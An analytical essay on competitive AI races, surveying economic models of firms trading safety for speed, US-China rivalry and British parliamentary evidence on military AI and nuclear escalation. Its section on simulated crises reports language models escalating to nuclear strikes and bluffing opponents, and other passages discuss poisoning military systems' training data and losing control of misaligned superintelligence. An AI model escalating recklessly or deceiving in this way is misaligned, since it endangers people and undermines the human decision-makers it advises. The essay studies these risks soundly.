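A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. Racing instead of pacing increases a firm's speed by 1 − *g*, so each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β) when both race than when both pace. If the danger is smaller than this gain, both firms prefer racing, and no equilibrium keeps them at a safe pace permanently. A firm gains (1 − *g*)α by racing against a rival that always races. If the danger is larger than that, it is no longer an equilibrium for both firms to always race. Between these two cutoffs, the firms may end up either racing or pacing. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

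The race is most wasteful in the middle range. In Fudenberg and Koh's example with a danger of 0.9, both firms would do better if both paced. But a leader that slows until a determined rival catches up earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 if it races straight away. This small difference is enough to keep the race going. Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain but never removes the racing equilibrium.

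This account is more hopeful than Osborne's because greater risk makes restraint easier, provided that both firms know how great the risk is. The model assumes they do. If both underestimated it, they would behave as if they were in the low-danger range and race, taking a risk that neither would have accepted had it known the odds.

Even firms that understand the danger need to see what their rivals are doing. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by the same economists (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models firms that can never restart once they stop. When the danger is high enough, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does, so they need to coordinate. If each sees at once when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the danger outweighs the profit from going further. If the news travels slowly enough, both may race for ever, which makes disaster certain. Trust also matters,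 because if each firm thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Faster news does not always help, because at middling levels of trust it can give each firm a reason to wait for the other to stop first. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds the problem that companies use models internally before releasing them. The longer the gap between internal use and release, the bigger the lead a cheating firm can build before its rival finds out.

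Transparency is dangerous in the 2013 model, *Racing to the precipice*, but mostly helpful in the newer models. The teams in the 2013 model learn how close the race is and then choose their level of safety once, so they can use the information only to decide how much care to give up for a better chance of winning. Firms in the newer models can use it to check that a rival is keeping to a slower pace, and respond if it isn't. The newer models are a better guide for a government that wants companies to report their progress, because real companies also keep making decisions. But the older result still applies when information reveals a close race without giving anybody a way to slow it.

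Whether more competitors make things worse is less settled. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it towards speed and makes catastrophe more likely if any firm achieves AGI. Above a critical market size, a firm can expect to lose rather than gain from achieving AGI, but firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that stays out suffers just as much from a rival's catastrophe, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

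In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. According to UChicago News, extra resources may improve safety where there are few firms, because the firms can then do safety work alongside development. The model also supports the more innocent reading of the calls for intervention that Burnham had heard from people in AI companies, since a common rule relieves each firm of the pressure to keep up.

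*Competitively irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025), which opens with the American and German nuclear projects of 1942, reaches nearly the opposite result about the number of competitors. In its model, danger requires at least two competitors, but additional ones make everyone less reckless. The most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can be an equilibrium. Together, the models give good reason to think that having a rival is dangerous, but much weaker reason to think that five rivals are worse than two. This is relevant to a contest between the United States and China, which has only two main players.

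### How much of the danger comes from the race?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to estimate the size of the effect, which none of the evidence above gives. It considers three companies during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. It estimates that racing companies would put half their computing power into making AI more capable and get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that sets the same share for all three to maximise their joint payoff, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%.

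To explain the gap, Gan asks how much safer a month's delay would have to make things before a company accepted it. Under the common rule the answer is 0.25%, measured as a reduction in the total hazard over the period. That figure is the ordinary cost of waiting for profits. A racing company demands about 8.3%, which has three parts:

- 0.25% for waiting, as before.
- 0.5% because each of the three companies counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates.
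- 7.5% for the contest. A month's head start improves a company's odds against a rival by roughly 7.5%, it has two rivals, and the prize makes up half of what is at stake.

The contest's share of the danger depends on which cause is removed first. If winning no longer depended on speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%, which is 63 of the 69 percentage points that the common rule removes, or 91%. If instead each company first had to count all the danger it created, the chance would fall to 33%, and ending the contest would then account for only 39% of the 69 points. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe starts at 25%.

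These figures depend on chosen assumptions and should not be read as forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would choose to use half their computing power for research. The contest had to be strong because nothing else in the model could make them go so fast. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no strength of contest produces that behaviour. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5 to 10%, so anyone who accepts those estimates cannot use the headline numbers.

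The comparisons between policies are more useful than the totals. If one company alone slows to the pace a common rule would set, its rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the industry gets 27% of the safety that a rule for everyone would bring. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic about commitments by a single firm, since they expect its competitors to slow down in response. Rivals slow down in both models, but by different amounts. Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so in the model every company still has the same reason to hurry.

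The companies in Gan's model never cut their safety work, which stays at 5% of their computing power. They are dangerous because they reach powerful AI before that work has had time to accumulate. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, safety also advances at its own speed, whatever the firms do. Taking less care can therefore mean dropping a safeguard, as in the 2013 model, or reaching powerful AI too early. A company could truthfully tell MPs that it had never weakened a test and still be racing in the sense that matters most in these two models.

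### The triple risk

The models are mostly about companies, but Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) apply the same reasoning to the United States and China in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They argue that a state racing to build superintelligence runs three risks at once. It may lose the race. It may set off a war by speeding up military decisions and making each side fear that the balance of power is about to shift. And everyone, including the winner, may lose control of the AI.

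Their argument for the last of these starts from the claim that AGI is faster and easier to develop if nobody worries about making it safe. A race leaves less time to solve the alignment problem (getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend) and draws money and people away from that research. It also discourages the two countries from working on safety together and encourages secrecy, which gives the public less chance to debate the risks. A government can stop its own companies from undercutting one another on safety, but no authority can stop governments from doing so. Even if most developers are careful, the outcome may depend on the least cautious one.

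The strongest reply comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued in 2024 that the United States should compete hard to stay ahead because it could then use part of its lead to get safety right. The formula *D*/*e* is consistent with this, since twice the lead allows twice the safety. Rendall and colleagues answer that this assumes too much. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, and then accept American terms or be defeated with acceptable losses. The United States would have to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence is properly aligned. An American monopoly could also help a would-be dictator at home.

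Another difficulty is that the lead in *Racing to the precipice* depends on the teams' abilities, which nobody chooses. If both countries speed up to widen or close the gap, they may end up with the same gap as before and less time. Aschenbrenner's argument works best for a country that can gain a lead without provoking its rival into trying to catch up, for instance by guarding its secrets better.

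The risk of losing the race is the weakest part of the case against racing. If China is already racing, an American slowdown makes China more likely to reach superintelligence first, so this risk is a reason not to race only if American restraint would keep China from starting. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and much of their argument depends on that judgement. The argument about loss of control depends on it less, because a misaligned superintelligence would be equally bad for the United States whichever country built it. However, a country that expects its rival to build one anyway may see little point in abstaining.

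### Testing the assumptions

All of these arguments assume that taking care slows developers down. One objection is that unsafe AI doesn't work very well. In *AI arms race*, a forum discussion of the 2013 paper, a commenter suggested that developers would need at least some safety for their AI to be effective in the real world. The Commons business committee made a similar argument in 2026 when it said that trust helps growth. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives a good answer. Even if safety work adds to speed, the argument holds as long as that work adds less than whatever else the company could have spent the money on. A racing company will still do the safety work that makes its product better, but it will cut the work the argument is about, whose only result is a lower chance of a disaster that may never happen.

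This assumption rests on a less obvious one, that time makes AI safer. Delay helps in Gan's model because safety research continues in the meantime. If that research achieved nothing, waiting another month would only mean living with a dangerous system for longer, and even a common rule would not slow the companies down. Requiring racing companies to do more safety work also helps little, because they use some of the extra safety to go faster. When every company must spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, they put 75% into capability research instead of 50%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 54%.

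Being first may be worth less than Armstrong and colleagues assume, since in their model only the first AI counts. The research organisation RAND describes a view in which AGI transforms the economy but rivals invest and imitate until the early advantage is gone. The 2013 model can represent this as low enmity, because a team that expects to share the benefits will not much mind a rival winning. With an enmity of 0.1, a lead of 0.1 is enough for total safety. In Gan's model, arriving first does not guarantee the prize. A company that arrives a year before two rivals that arrive together has a 55% chance of winning it, compared with a third if all three arrive at the same time. When Gan makes the contest half as decisive, the chance of catastrophe drops from 75% to 49%. The argument therefore still holds if the winner has to share the prize, but it is weaker, and how much weaker depends on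 how long a lead in AI lasts.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a first-mover advantage can lead firms to deploy AI too early, but that firms may also wait to learn from a rival's experiments at no cost to themselves. Waiting seems more plausible for a bank deciding whether to install AI agents than for a laboratory trying to build superintelligence, because the rival's experiment might cause a catastrophe that leaves no chance to learn from it.

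An argument about military competition depends most on the assumption that states behave like firms, which is also the hardest assumption to defend. Fudenberg and Koh say in a footnote to each of their papers that the results might also apply to the United States and China, but they do not develop the idea, and their equations are about profits.

Governments have more reason for caution than the companies in these models, which can lose only their future profits, because a government also has a population to lose. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms which cared about losses to society would find it easier to pace themselves, so a government that cares about its citizens should too. The harm may also be less evenly spread than the models assume. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the 2013 model gives every competitor a payoff of zero after a disaster. Many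 weapons, however, would harm a careless competitor more than the rest. *Information Hazards in AI Races*, which models arms races, mentions a common explanation that states have seldom used biological weapons because they are quite likely to infect the user.

The other differences have the opposite effect. States may fear conquest, whereas companies compete for customers, so enmity between states could be much higher. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Anyone who meant it literally had an enmity above 1, a case that Armstrong and colleagues mention but exclude. States also hide their weapons programmes more thoroughly than companies hide their products, so a rival takes longer to notice that someone has stopped pacing.

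At least one government has talked as the models predict. The website Lawfare reports that Pete Hegseth, as US defence secretary, ordered the armed forces to integrate AI into a variety of systems on the grounds that military AI would be a race in which speed wins. He said that going too slowly was a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". This is almost exactly the choice between capability and safety that a team makes in *Racing to the precipice*, and Hegseth chose capability because of a rival. But his statement only sets priorities, and does not show that any commander has skipped a test. Its relevance also depends on which system he had in mind, because the models apply fully only to AI whose failure would be as bad for bystanders as for the army that hurried. If a drone misidentifies its targets, the force that fields it may be the first to suffer, and so has its own reasons to fix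 the fault.

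## The view that military AI makes war harder to contain

An army can test its AI thoroughly, keep it under control and still end up in a bigger war than it wanted. This second route to catastrophe is possible without superintelligence and, in some versions, without any software fault. But the war would have to escalate to nuclear weapons, or something as destructive, because a conventional war could be terrible without killing enough people to count as a catastrophe in this sense. Most of the argument is therefore about nuclear states.

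The fullest British version of this view is in the evidence that a Lords committee heard in 2023 before it wrote *Proceed with Caution*. On 11 May, Lawrence Freedman, emeritus professor of war studies at King's College London, told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023) that some escalation is deliberate. A losing country may raise the level of violence because it thinks it can win at that higher level. Other escalation is inadvertent and comes from confusion or planted false information. People who worry about AI mostly have inadvertent escalation in mind, but Freedman noted that politicians under pressure may also escalate deliberately because they believe something false.

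### The minutes before a decision

An American president would have about 30 minutes to respond to a Russian intercontinental missile, and as little as 15 if it came from a submarine. James Johnson, a lecturer in strategic studies at Aberdeen, gave these figures to the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023) on 15 June.

Faster analysis ought to give a president more time to decide how to respond to an incoming missile. Suppose the missile takes 15 minutes to arrive and officers need ten minutes to work out what the radar has picked up, leaving the president five. If AI does the analysis in two minutes, the president has 13. Johnson reported that opponents of a bill in the US Congress made a similar argument. The bill would deny funds for launching nuclear weapons automatically without meaningful human control, and its opponents thought AI could clarify matters for a president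 who had very little time.

Yet several witnesses expected AI to leave leaders with less time. Charles Ovink, a political affairs officer in King's UN office, told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023) on 30 March that faster analysis "may compress the decision-making timeframe" and cause misunderstandings between nuclear states. Both views can be right, because an army can give the minutes it saves to its leaders or use them to strike sooner, and a rival may take away the time it gains. If the rival uses AI to prepare an attack that arrives with only eight minutes' warning, the president in the example has six minutes instead of 13. That is one minute more than before anybody had AI, but officers no longer spend ten minutes checking the radar. A state that fears such an attack cannot easily go back to the slower check, even if it trusts its officers more than its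 software.

### False data and hidden attackers

King was as worried about attacks on nuclear command systems as about AI in the weapons themselves. He said somebody could use AI to "spoof, hack or even deepfake" an early-warning system so that it falsely reported a nuclear strike, and the culprit might be a third party with no nuclear weapons of its own. The leaders of the targeted state would then be in a "use it or lose it" position, having to launch their weapons or risk losing them on the ground.

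An attacker can also interfere earlier by poisoning the data a system learns from, a danger James Black of RAND Europe raised at the 20 April meeting of the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023). A system that learned from sound data can still misread its inputs. Ovink said that a few stickers on a stop sign can make a driverless car mistake the sign for something else, even when nobody meant to deceive the car. An attacker can also deliberately design an input that looks normal to people but that the software misreads.

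Ovink added in a note to the transcript that armed forces also have much less data than civilian developers, and that an AI trained on one war may learn patterns peculiar to that war. Nuclear early warning is an extreme case because nobody has ever recorded a nuclear missile attack. Engineers must train and test a warning system on simulations and guess how well it would recognise a real attack.

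Ovink also said AI can make military actions hard to attribute. If an unmarked drone sinks a patrol boat, the victim may blame the wrong country or mistake a malfunction for a deliberate attack. Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) thought this could lower the threshold for armed conflict, because a state that expected to escape blame might attempt operations it would otherwise avoid. He added that robots in general create this problem, whether or not they choose their own targets.

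Rivalry gives each side a reason to corrupt the other's data, and to field its own systems before it knows how they respond to corrupted data. Ovink doubted that anyone had a proven way to test systems that adapt to their surroundings, since the same test may give different results each time. A cautious army would wait for a proven test, but Boulanin feared that some would "adopt irresponsibly just because they feel the urge to keep up". Yasmin Afina of Chatham House, a foreign policy institute, pointed to Ukraine, where forces were reportedly using highly experimental AI from Palantir and Clearview. She did not doubt that other states might want to deploy something similar in response, though she thought regulation could restrain them.

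Kenneth Payne, professor of strategy at King's College London, attributed this pressure to the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make its rival less safe, so both arm. He thought the public would hold military machines to a higher standard than soldiers, but that the dilemma would work against this. He expected the standards for weapons to end up lower than those for driverless cars or medical robots.

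Boulanin gave a good reason to doubt that this pressure always prevails. He called the military a slow sector, in which states must review the legality of a new weapon before they use it and the risk of failure discourages them from deploying it too early. This is more reassuring about weapons that armies use often, whose faults soon show, than about nuclear warning systems, which may run for decades before a fault matters.

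### Deciding in advance

Jess Whittlestone and Richard Moulange listed unintended escalation and the undermining of nuclear deterrence as separate dangers in written evidence that the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee summarised in 2023. Their recommendations were more general. *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) inquiry*, a page from Whittlestone's think tank, CLTR, lists stronger institutions around the regulators, rules that better anticipate extreme risks, and work with other countries on shared risks.

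Deterrence depends on each side's belief that the other could still retaliate after the worst possible attack. *AI and Nuclear Analysis and Recommendations* (2023), from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, describes how AI might weaken that belief. Better surveillance would reduce the deterrent value of a nuclear stockpile, presumably because a rival could find the submarines and mobile launchers that are supposed to survive a first strike. Cyber-attacks could also make the arsenal vulnerable. Even if the rival has not mastered these capabilities, a government that suspects its submarines are no longer hidden has a reason to want to be able to launch more quickly.

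It could get one by delegating launch authority in advance to officers or a machine. A "dead hand" is a system that would retaliate automatically after an attack had killed the country's leaders. King called the use of AI for this extremely dangerous, though he accepted that some people think it might temporarily strengthen deterrence, since a rival has less to gain from killing a president if the missiles will launch anyway. But a false alarm that a president might have doubted could then start a nuclear war. The delegating state protects itself against a deliberate attack but accepts a higher risk of accidental war. Much of that extra risk falls on the country its missiles target, much as careless developers in the economic models pass risk on to others.

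Johnson told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that if the United States declared a policy of developing automated launch, "its adversaries would follow suit pretty swiftly". He thought the security dilemma and the advantage of moving first would inevitably bring AI into nuclear forces to some degree, although he saw no good logic for putting it there. Judging from open sources, he thought Russia and China were already rapidly integrating AI into their command systems. Much of this is his own judgement, and he admitted that secrecy makes nuclear command hard to discuss candidly. A gradual spread of AI through sensors and communications would not prove that anyone was about to automate a launch.

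Secrecy about delegation can do harm even when neither side has delegated any decisions to machines. Payne told peers about a war game that RAND ran in the United States, in which teams of people and machines faced each other. Neither side knew how much the other had handed over to automatic decision-makers, so each felt it had to "jump the gun", and the violence rose quickly. A single tabletop exercise is weak evidence of how often real commanders would do the same. But better engineering would not remove this cause of escalation, because the players were reacting to what they imagined about the other side's machines.

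A state might also let AI make decisions in a border skirmish that it would never delegate in a nuclear crisis. HCSS's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2025), a policy note from a Dutch strategic studies centre, starts from the "stability-instability paradox", the idea that nuclear weapons prevent large wars but allow small ones to continue because neither side expects the other to risk annihilation over a minor clash. The note argues that AI has intensified this paradox by shortening decision times and automating critical processes. Autonomous drones could make a small clash seem low-risk to start, and then fight it too fast for either government to judge whether it had grown.

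The Lords committee wanted a ban on AI in nuclear command, but the government did not accept it. When the Ministry of Defence was asked in February 2026 what safeguards it had for AI in the systems around Britain's nuclear-armed submarines, Luke Pollard, a defence minister, replied that research to understand and reduce the risks was under way, according to Parallel Parliament's *Nuclear Weapons* (2026). The ministry had said much the same about escalation two years earlier.

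### Keith Dear's speed bumps

Automated military systems may respond to one another too quickly for a person to step in. Keith Dear, a former military intelligence officer who had advised the prime minister on science and was then at the technology company Fujitsu, compared this problem to one in finance. Computer programs now complete trades in 0.004 seconds, and one program's mistake can set off others and cause a "flash crash", in which prices collapse within minutes. Markets therefore have a "speed bump", a very short delay that lets other programs catch errors. Dear described this to the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee as "machines guarding machines". He added that the AI company Anthropic was using one AI to train another to behave as people wanted. With such guards in place, he expected the number of military flash crashes to stay "broadly flat".

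The Lords chair, Lord Lisvane, asked where one would set the speed bumps. Dear replied that speed bumps carry their own risks. In finance, he said, a one-millisecond delay reportedly costs a firm hundreds of millions of dollars a year if its competitors don't have the same delay. A regulator can solve this by imposing the same delay on everyone, but "you cannot do that in war".

This concession considerably weakens his forecast. Guard programs may well work, but an army that pauses to let them work is slower than an enemy that doesn't, and nobody can make the enemy pause too. The comparison with finance also overstates how well guards would work in war. An exchange can suspend trading for an afternoon and cancel obviously mistaken trades, while nobody can cancel a missile strike. A stock-market guard can flag any price far outside the recent range, but in war an order that looks bizarre may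 be the right response to a surprise attack, and blocking it could lose the battle.

The danger of a pause depends on what a state could lose during it. A country whose submarines would survive any first strike can wait for a second opinion, or until morning. If it starts to doubt that they would survive, waiting looks reckless. The erosion of deterrence that Whittlestone and Moulange warned about would therefore also weaken the safeguard that Dear was relying on.

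Black doubted that speed was the main issue. He said that escalation also depends on safeguards and on how well each side understands the other, and that AI could improve a government's grasp of how its rival thinks and would read a particular signal. But the rival will be using AI for the same purpose. Each side must then predict how the other's AI will affect the other's leaders, who are making the same prediction about their rival. Black called these questions recursive, and thought that Cold War deterrence theory, which assumed two sides and human decision-makers, was poorly suited to them.

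### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tried to observe some of this by having language models act as governments. In an early experiment, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had one model play all eight countries in an imaginary world for 14 turns, choosing each time from 27 actions that ranged from peaceful talks to a nuclear strike. They tested five models in three opening situations: a calm one, an invasion and a cyber-attack. All five models escalated to some extent, in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to build up the countries' forces against one another, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The most violent was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training in following instructions and avoiding harm. All five models are now obsolete, so the experiment is mainly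 of historical interest.

In a harsher test, Payne set three models from 2025, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, against one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers in disputes over borders, scarce resources and the survival of a regime. Their options ranged from surrender and diplomatic protest to full strategic nuclear war. Tech Newsday's *AI war games show high rates of nuclear escalation* (2026) reports that the models played 21 games over 329 turns and wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning. In 20 of the 21 games (95%), at least one model used a tactical nuclear weapon, the kind meant for the battlefield.

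King's College London described the same figure differently, reporting in *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) that the models escalated by threatening nuclear strikes. The distinction matters because a threat kills nobody, and leaders have sometimes used one to end a crisis. But Payne's own summary, relayed by Belshaw in *It's so over*, supports the more alarming version. He reported that almost all the games saw the use of tactical weapons and that three quarters reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. Payne noticed little horror at that prospect in what the models wrote.

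The models also played with some skill. In 2023 Payne told the Lords about tests in which GPT-4 was about as good as a ten-year-old at working out what other people believe. In these games the newer models reasoned about their opponents' beliefs and bluffed about what they would do. Bluffing has long been part of nuclear bargaining, but it can easily cause a war by misunderstanding, particularly if the opponent is a program that bluffs too.

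These results do not forecast how a real crisis would go. There were only 21 games, the escalation ladder made nuclear weapons easily available, and the models faced no real losses. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, describes its author's later study, which builds on Payne's work but aims to be more realistic. It examines American nuclear strategy in concrete situations, including a crisis with China over Taiwan in 2030, and draws on exercises with human players. In the author's view, Payne's abstract scenarios offer "limited insights into real-world escalation dynamics". Because the new study has a different design, it cannot confirm or overturn the 95% figure.

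Payne agrees that no government would let a language model decide on nuclear war, which is the obvious objection to all such experiments. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," he says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). But he adds that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions, and will do so more as they improve. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* likewise reports that defence and intelligence agencies increasingly rely on AI to find patterns in intelligence and plan for contingencies. The RUSI author also thinks AI will matter most by changing how people think about escalation and risk, though not necessarily for the worse.

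An AI system's advice can mislead a leader even if the leader keeps every formal power to decide. Freedman worried that people would rely on answers without knowing how the system had weighed the evidence. He told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that when such systems fail "precisely because we trust them to work well", the consequences can be larger. Committee member Baroness Hodgson gave an example from a conventional war in the April 2024 debate, which Parallel Parliament records. She cited reports that Israeli forces in Gaza had spent 20 seconds considering each target that their Lavender system identified. If the reports are right, a person approved each strike but had hardly any time to question the system's choice of target.

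This reply is persuasive about targeting but less so about nuclear war, where a president would have other advisers and would strongly wish not to be remembered for the decision. A government that knows its software recommends force too readily can also discount those recommendations. That becomes harder if the government believes a rival is acting immediately on advice from the rival's own software, because the rival may strike while the government questions a recommendation.

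### Uses that make war easier to contain

Some military automation has been saving lives for years without alarming many people. According to Freedman, Israel's Iron Dome calculates where incoming rockets will land and assigns interceptors only to those that would do harm, all in seconds. A person could not do this in time. Phalanx, a gun system on warships, has an automatic mode in which it finds and fires at incoming missiles or aircraft. Boulanin cited it to peers as an example of a weapon that already meets his definition of autonomous. Ovink thought it relatively uncontroversial because it is meant for use at sea, where there should be few civilians.

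Freedman's best example in favour of such machines came from the 1991 Gulf War. An officer on a British warship had to decide whether an object heading for an American ship was a missile or an airliner. He correctly judged that it was a missile and shot it down, but nobody could work out how he had known. Investigators later found that the radar trace began at the shore, whereas an airliner would have come from further away. Freedman argued that a computer could have made the same inference, so an officer would not have had to rely on a hunch.

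Defences like these can also keep a conflict small. A government whose cities are safe from rockets is under less pressure to retaliate for each salvo, and its leaders have more time to think. Freedman said that AI handles narrow problems well when there is plenty of information, but becomes less reliable as the problem broadens or the information gets worse. He wanted people to keep control of decisions to attack. Air defence is a narrow problem with plenty of information. Nuclear warning is equally narrow, but there are almost no real attacks to learn from, and advising a president in a crisis is an extremely broad problem.

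Competition has not always pushed armies towards more autonomy. The Harpy, an Israeli drone from the 1990s, circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar and then destroys it. Boulanin told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that makers first intended such weapons to be fully autonomous, but that newer versions let an operator steer them or call off the attack, because armed forces want to keep some control. This is evidence against the idea that rivals must always hand more control to machines, but it dates from early 2023, and jamming has since given both sides in Ukraine a reason to build drones that can finish an attack without a radio link.

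Better early warning is probably the most valuable military use of AI, if it works. A system that can tell a weather rocket from a missile prevents a false alarm, and a state that trusts its sensors can wait before responding. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) acknowledges that AI improves strategic warning as well as targeting. It also finds that AI brings new vulnerabilities and uncertainty, which could destabilise deterrence and raise the risk of inadvertent nuclear escalation. Whether the benefits outweigh the risks depends heavily on whether an adversary can tamper with the system, which a state cannot fully test if the adversary keeps its best methods secret.

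More precise weapons could also make war either easier or harder to contain. Military planners told Boulanin's institute that autonomous weapons might aim better than unguided shells and so carry smaller charges, which would spare civilians and remove one motive for revenge. Dear proposed comparing how often people and machines make mistakes in the same simulated situations. If the machines made fewer, he said, it would be unethical not to delegate to them. Ovink said that nobody had yet demonstrated the claimed improvement. Greater accuracy would also let a state aim conventional missiles at nuclear silos or command bunkers. If a country can destroy its rival's nuclear weapons without using its own, the rival has a strong reason to launch early. Johnson asked the British government to support research on AI in such conventional weapons as well as in nuclear systems, mainly to prevent accidents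 and inadvertent escalation.

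## The view that falling behind is the greater danger

Many British politicians and officials accept that military AI could make wars harder to contain, but still want the armed forces to adopt it faster. They reason that enemies will use it whatever Britain does. A country that held back would face the same dangers with weaker forces, and might invite an attack that stronger forces would have deterred.

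### Peers, officials and the defence industry

Lord Hamilton of Epsom, a Conservative former defence minister, made this case on 19 April 2024, when the Lords debated *Proceed with Caution*. He had served on the committee that wrote the report, and had feared that it would want to regulate military AI out of existence. He told peers that Britain would be at "a serious disadvantage" if its enemies adopted AI enthusiastically and it did not (Hansard, 2024). He wanted to use AI to save soldiers' lives and win wars. He also pointed out that industry once hoped to borrow from military research, but American technology companies now spend so much on research that armed forces borrow from civilian industry. This strengthens his argument, because a government that cancels its own weapons programme cannot stop an enemy from adapting civilian software. Hamilton made an exception for nuclear weapons,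 which he wanted people to control because machines "can very easily go wrong".

Lord Houghton, a former chief of the defence staff who had also sat on the committee, complained that some of its witnesses were "technical doom-mongers" and that others turned a practical problem of managing a battlefield into an impossibly complex ethical one. He asked the minister to promise that the government would not let "undue caution" hold back progress. He said that regulation would constrain Britain in ways that would not trouble many of its potential enemies, and that a poorly funded military had to be technically ambitious. He declared that he advised three companies with an interest in military AI. His best evidence was that the armed forces of countries like Britain already work under detailed rules on lethal force, so new limits on weapons may add less safety than campaigners suppose. That is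 a good reason for confidence about weapons, but not about general-purpose AI models, which have no comparable body of rules.

Earl Attlee made the argument in the debate that is hardest for supporters of limits to answer. He argued that, with both sides in Ukraine jamming each other's drones, a country fighting for survival would have to use drones that find and attack targets by themselves, or else lose the war or suffer heavy casualties. He did not welcome this, and warned that a drone might attack an enemy battalion that had plainly given up, with its vehicles parked in the open and its soldiers around campfires, when a competent officer would not. He concedes much of Osborne's third premise, that competitors drop their safeguards, because he describes a state giving up human approval under pressure from an enemy, but he thinks the state would be right to do so.

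The minister who replied, the Earl of Minto, repeated the ministry's objections to a legal definition and called a swift international agreement on lethal autonomous weapons "a gift to our adversaries". He also said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. A narrowly drafted treaty banning them would therefore take away nothing that Britain said it wanted. But if Attlee is right, Britain might want such weapons in a desperate war, and the minister's assurance would be less reliable than it sounded.

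In the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), Baroness Hodgson asked Lord Sedwill, the former National Security Adviser, whether hostile states' AI weapons create a compulsion to build them too. He answered that Britain, as a medium-sized power, lacks the mass of the biggest powers and so "cannot afford to fall behind". Better equipment and training can make up for numbers, as they did for Israel in the Six-Day War of 1967. His one recommendation was to invest, and to accept more risk than governments usually do. Sedwill declared that he was on the board of BAE Systems, the arms manufacturer.

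He also said that risk is "threat minus capability", so capability must grow when the threat grows. He was talking about dangers such as cyber attacks on phone networks, where the formula works well because protecting British phones threatens nobody. It works less well for weapons that can attack, because of the security dilemma, in which Britain's capability is part of the threat that Russia sees.

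The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) makes the same argument. The ministry called the spread of AI "irresistible" and wrote that those who adapted would prosper while the rest fell behind. It expected adversaries, who take more risks, to use AI in ways Britain would consider unacceptable on legal, ethical or safety grounds, and treated this as a reason for Britain to move quickly. Such behaviour by adversaries could equally be a reason for patience, since an enemy that fields untested AI may be the first to suffer when it fails. The ministry still wanted its own systems to be trustworthy, and promised to consider "extreme and even existential risks".

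By September 2025, the complaint was that Britain had good AI but could not get it to its soldiers. *AI in Military and Defence* (2025) contains evidence given to the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI, an informal group of MPs and peers without a select committee's standing. The group's secretariat concluded that Britain risked being "out-deployed" rather than out-innovated. Rob Bassett Cross, who runs the defence AI company Adarga, said the Ministry of Defence bought software as if it were hardware, fixing the specification years ahead, so successful prototypes never reached the front line. He thought doubling the budget would not help if this continued. He said failing to adopt AI had become "an anti-deterrent", because adversaries judge a state by how quickly it can field new capabilities.

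Adarga sells the kind of product he wanted the ministry to buy faster, though the Defence Committee had made similar complaints about procurement. His claim about deterrence is harder to assess. Adversaries may well notice slow adoption, but he gave no example of a state that had been attacked because it lacked AI.

Group Captain Andrew Tidmarsh of the Royal Air Force, another witness to the group, disputed the assumption that a faster force must be less careful. In his research, AI systems took a test of ethical judgement and gave answers closer to British Army values than Army officers did. He still wanted people in control, but said that putting a person at the wrong point in a fast decision could increase the risk. His results are only a modest reason to trust AI with more decisions, because a written test is much easier than a battle, where information may be false and the enemy is trying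 to deceive the machine.

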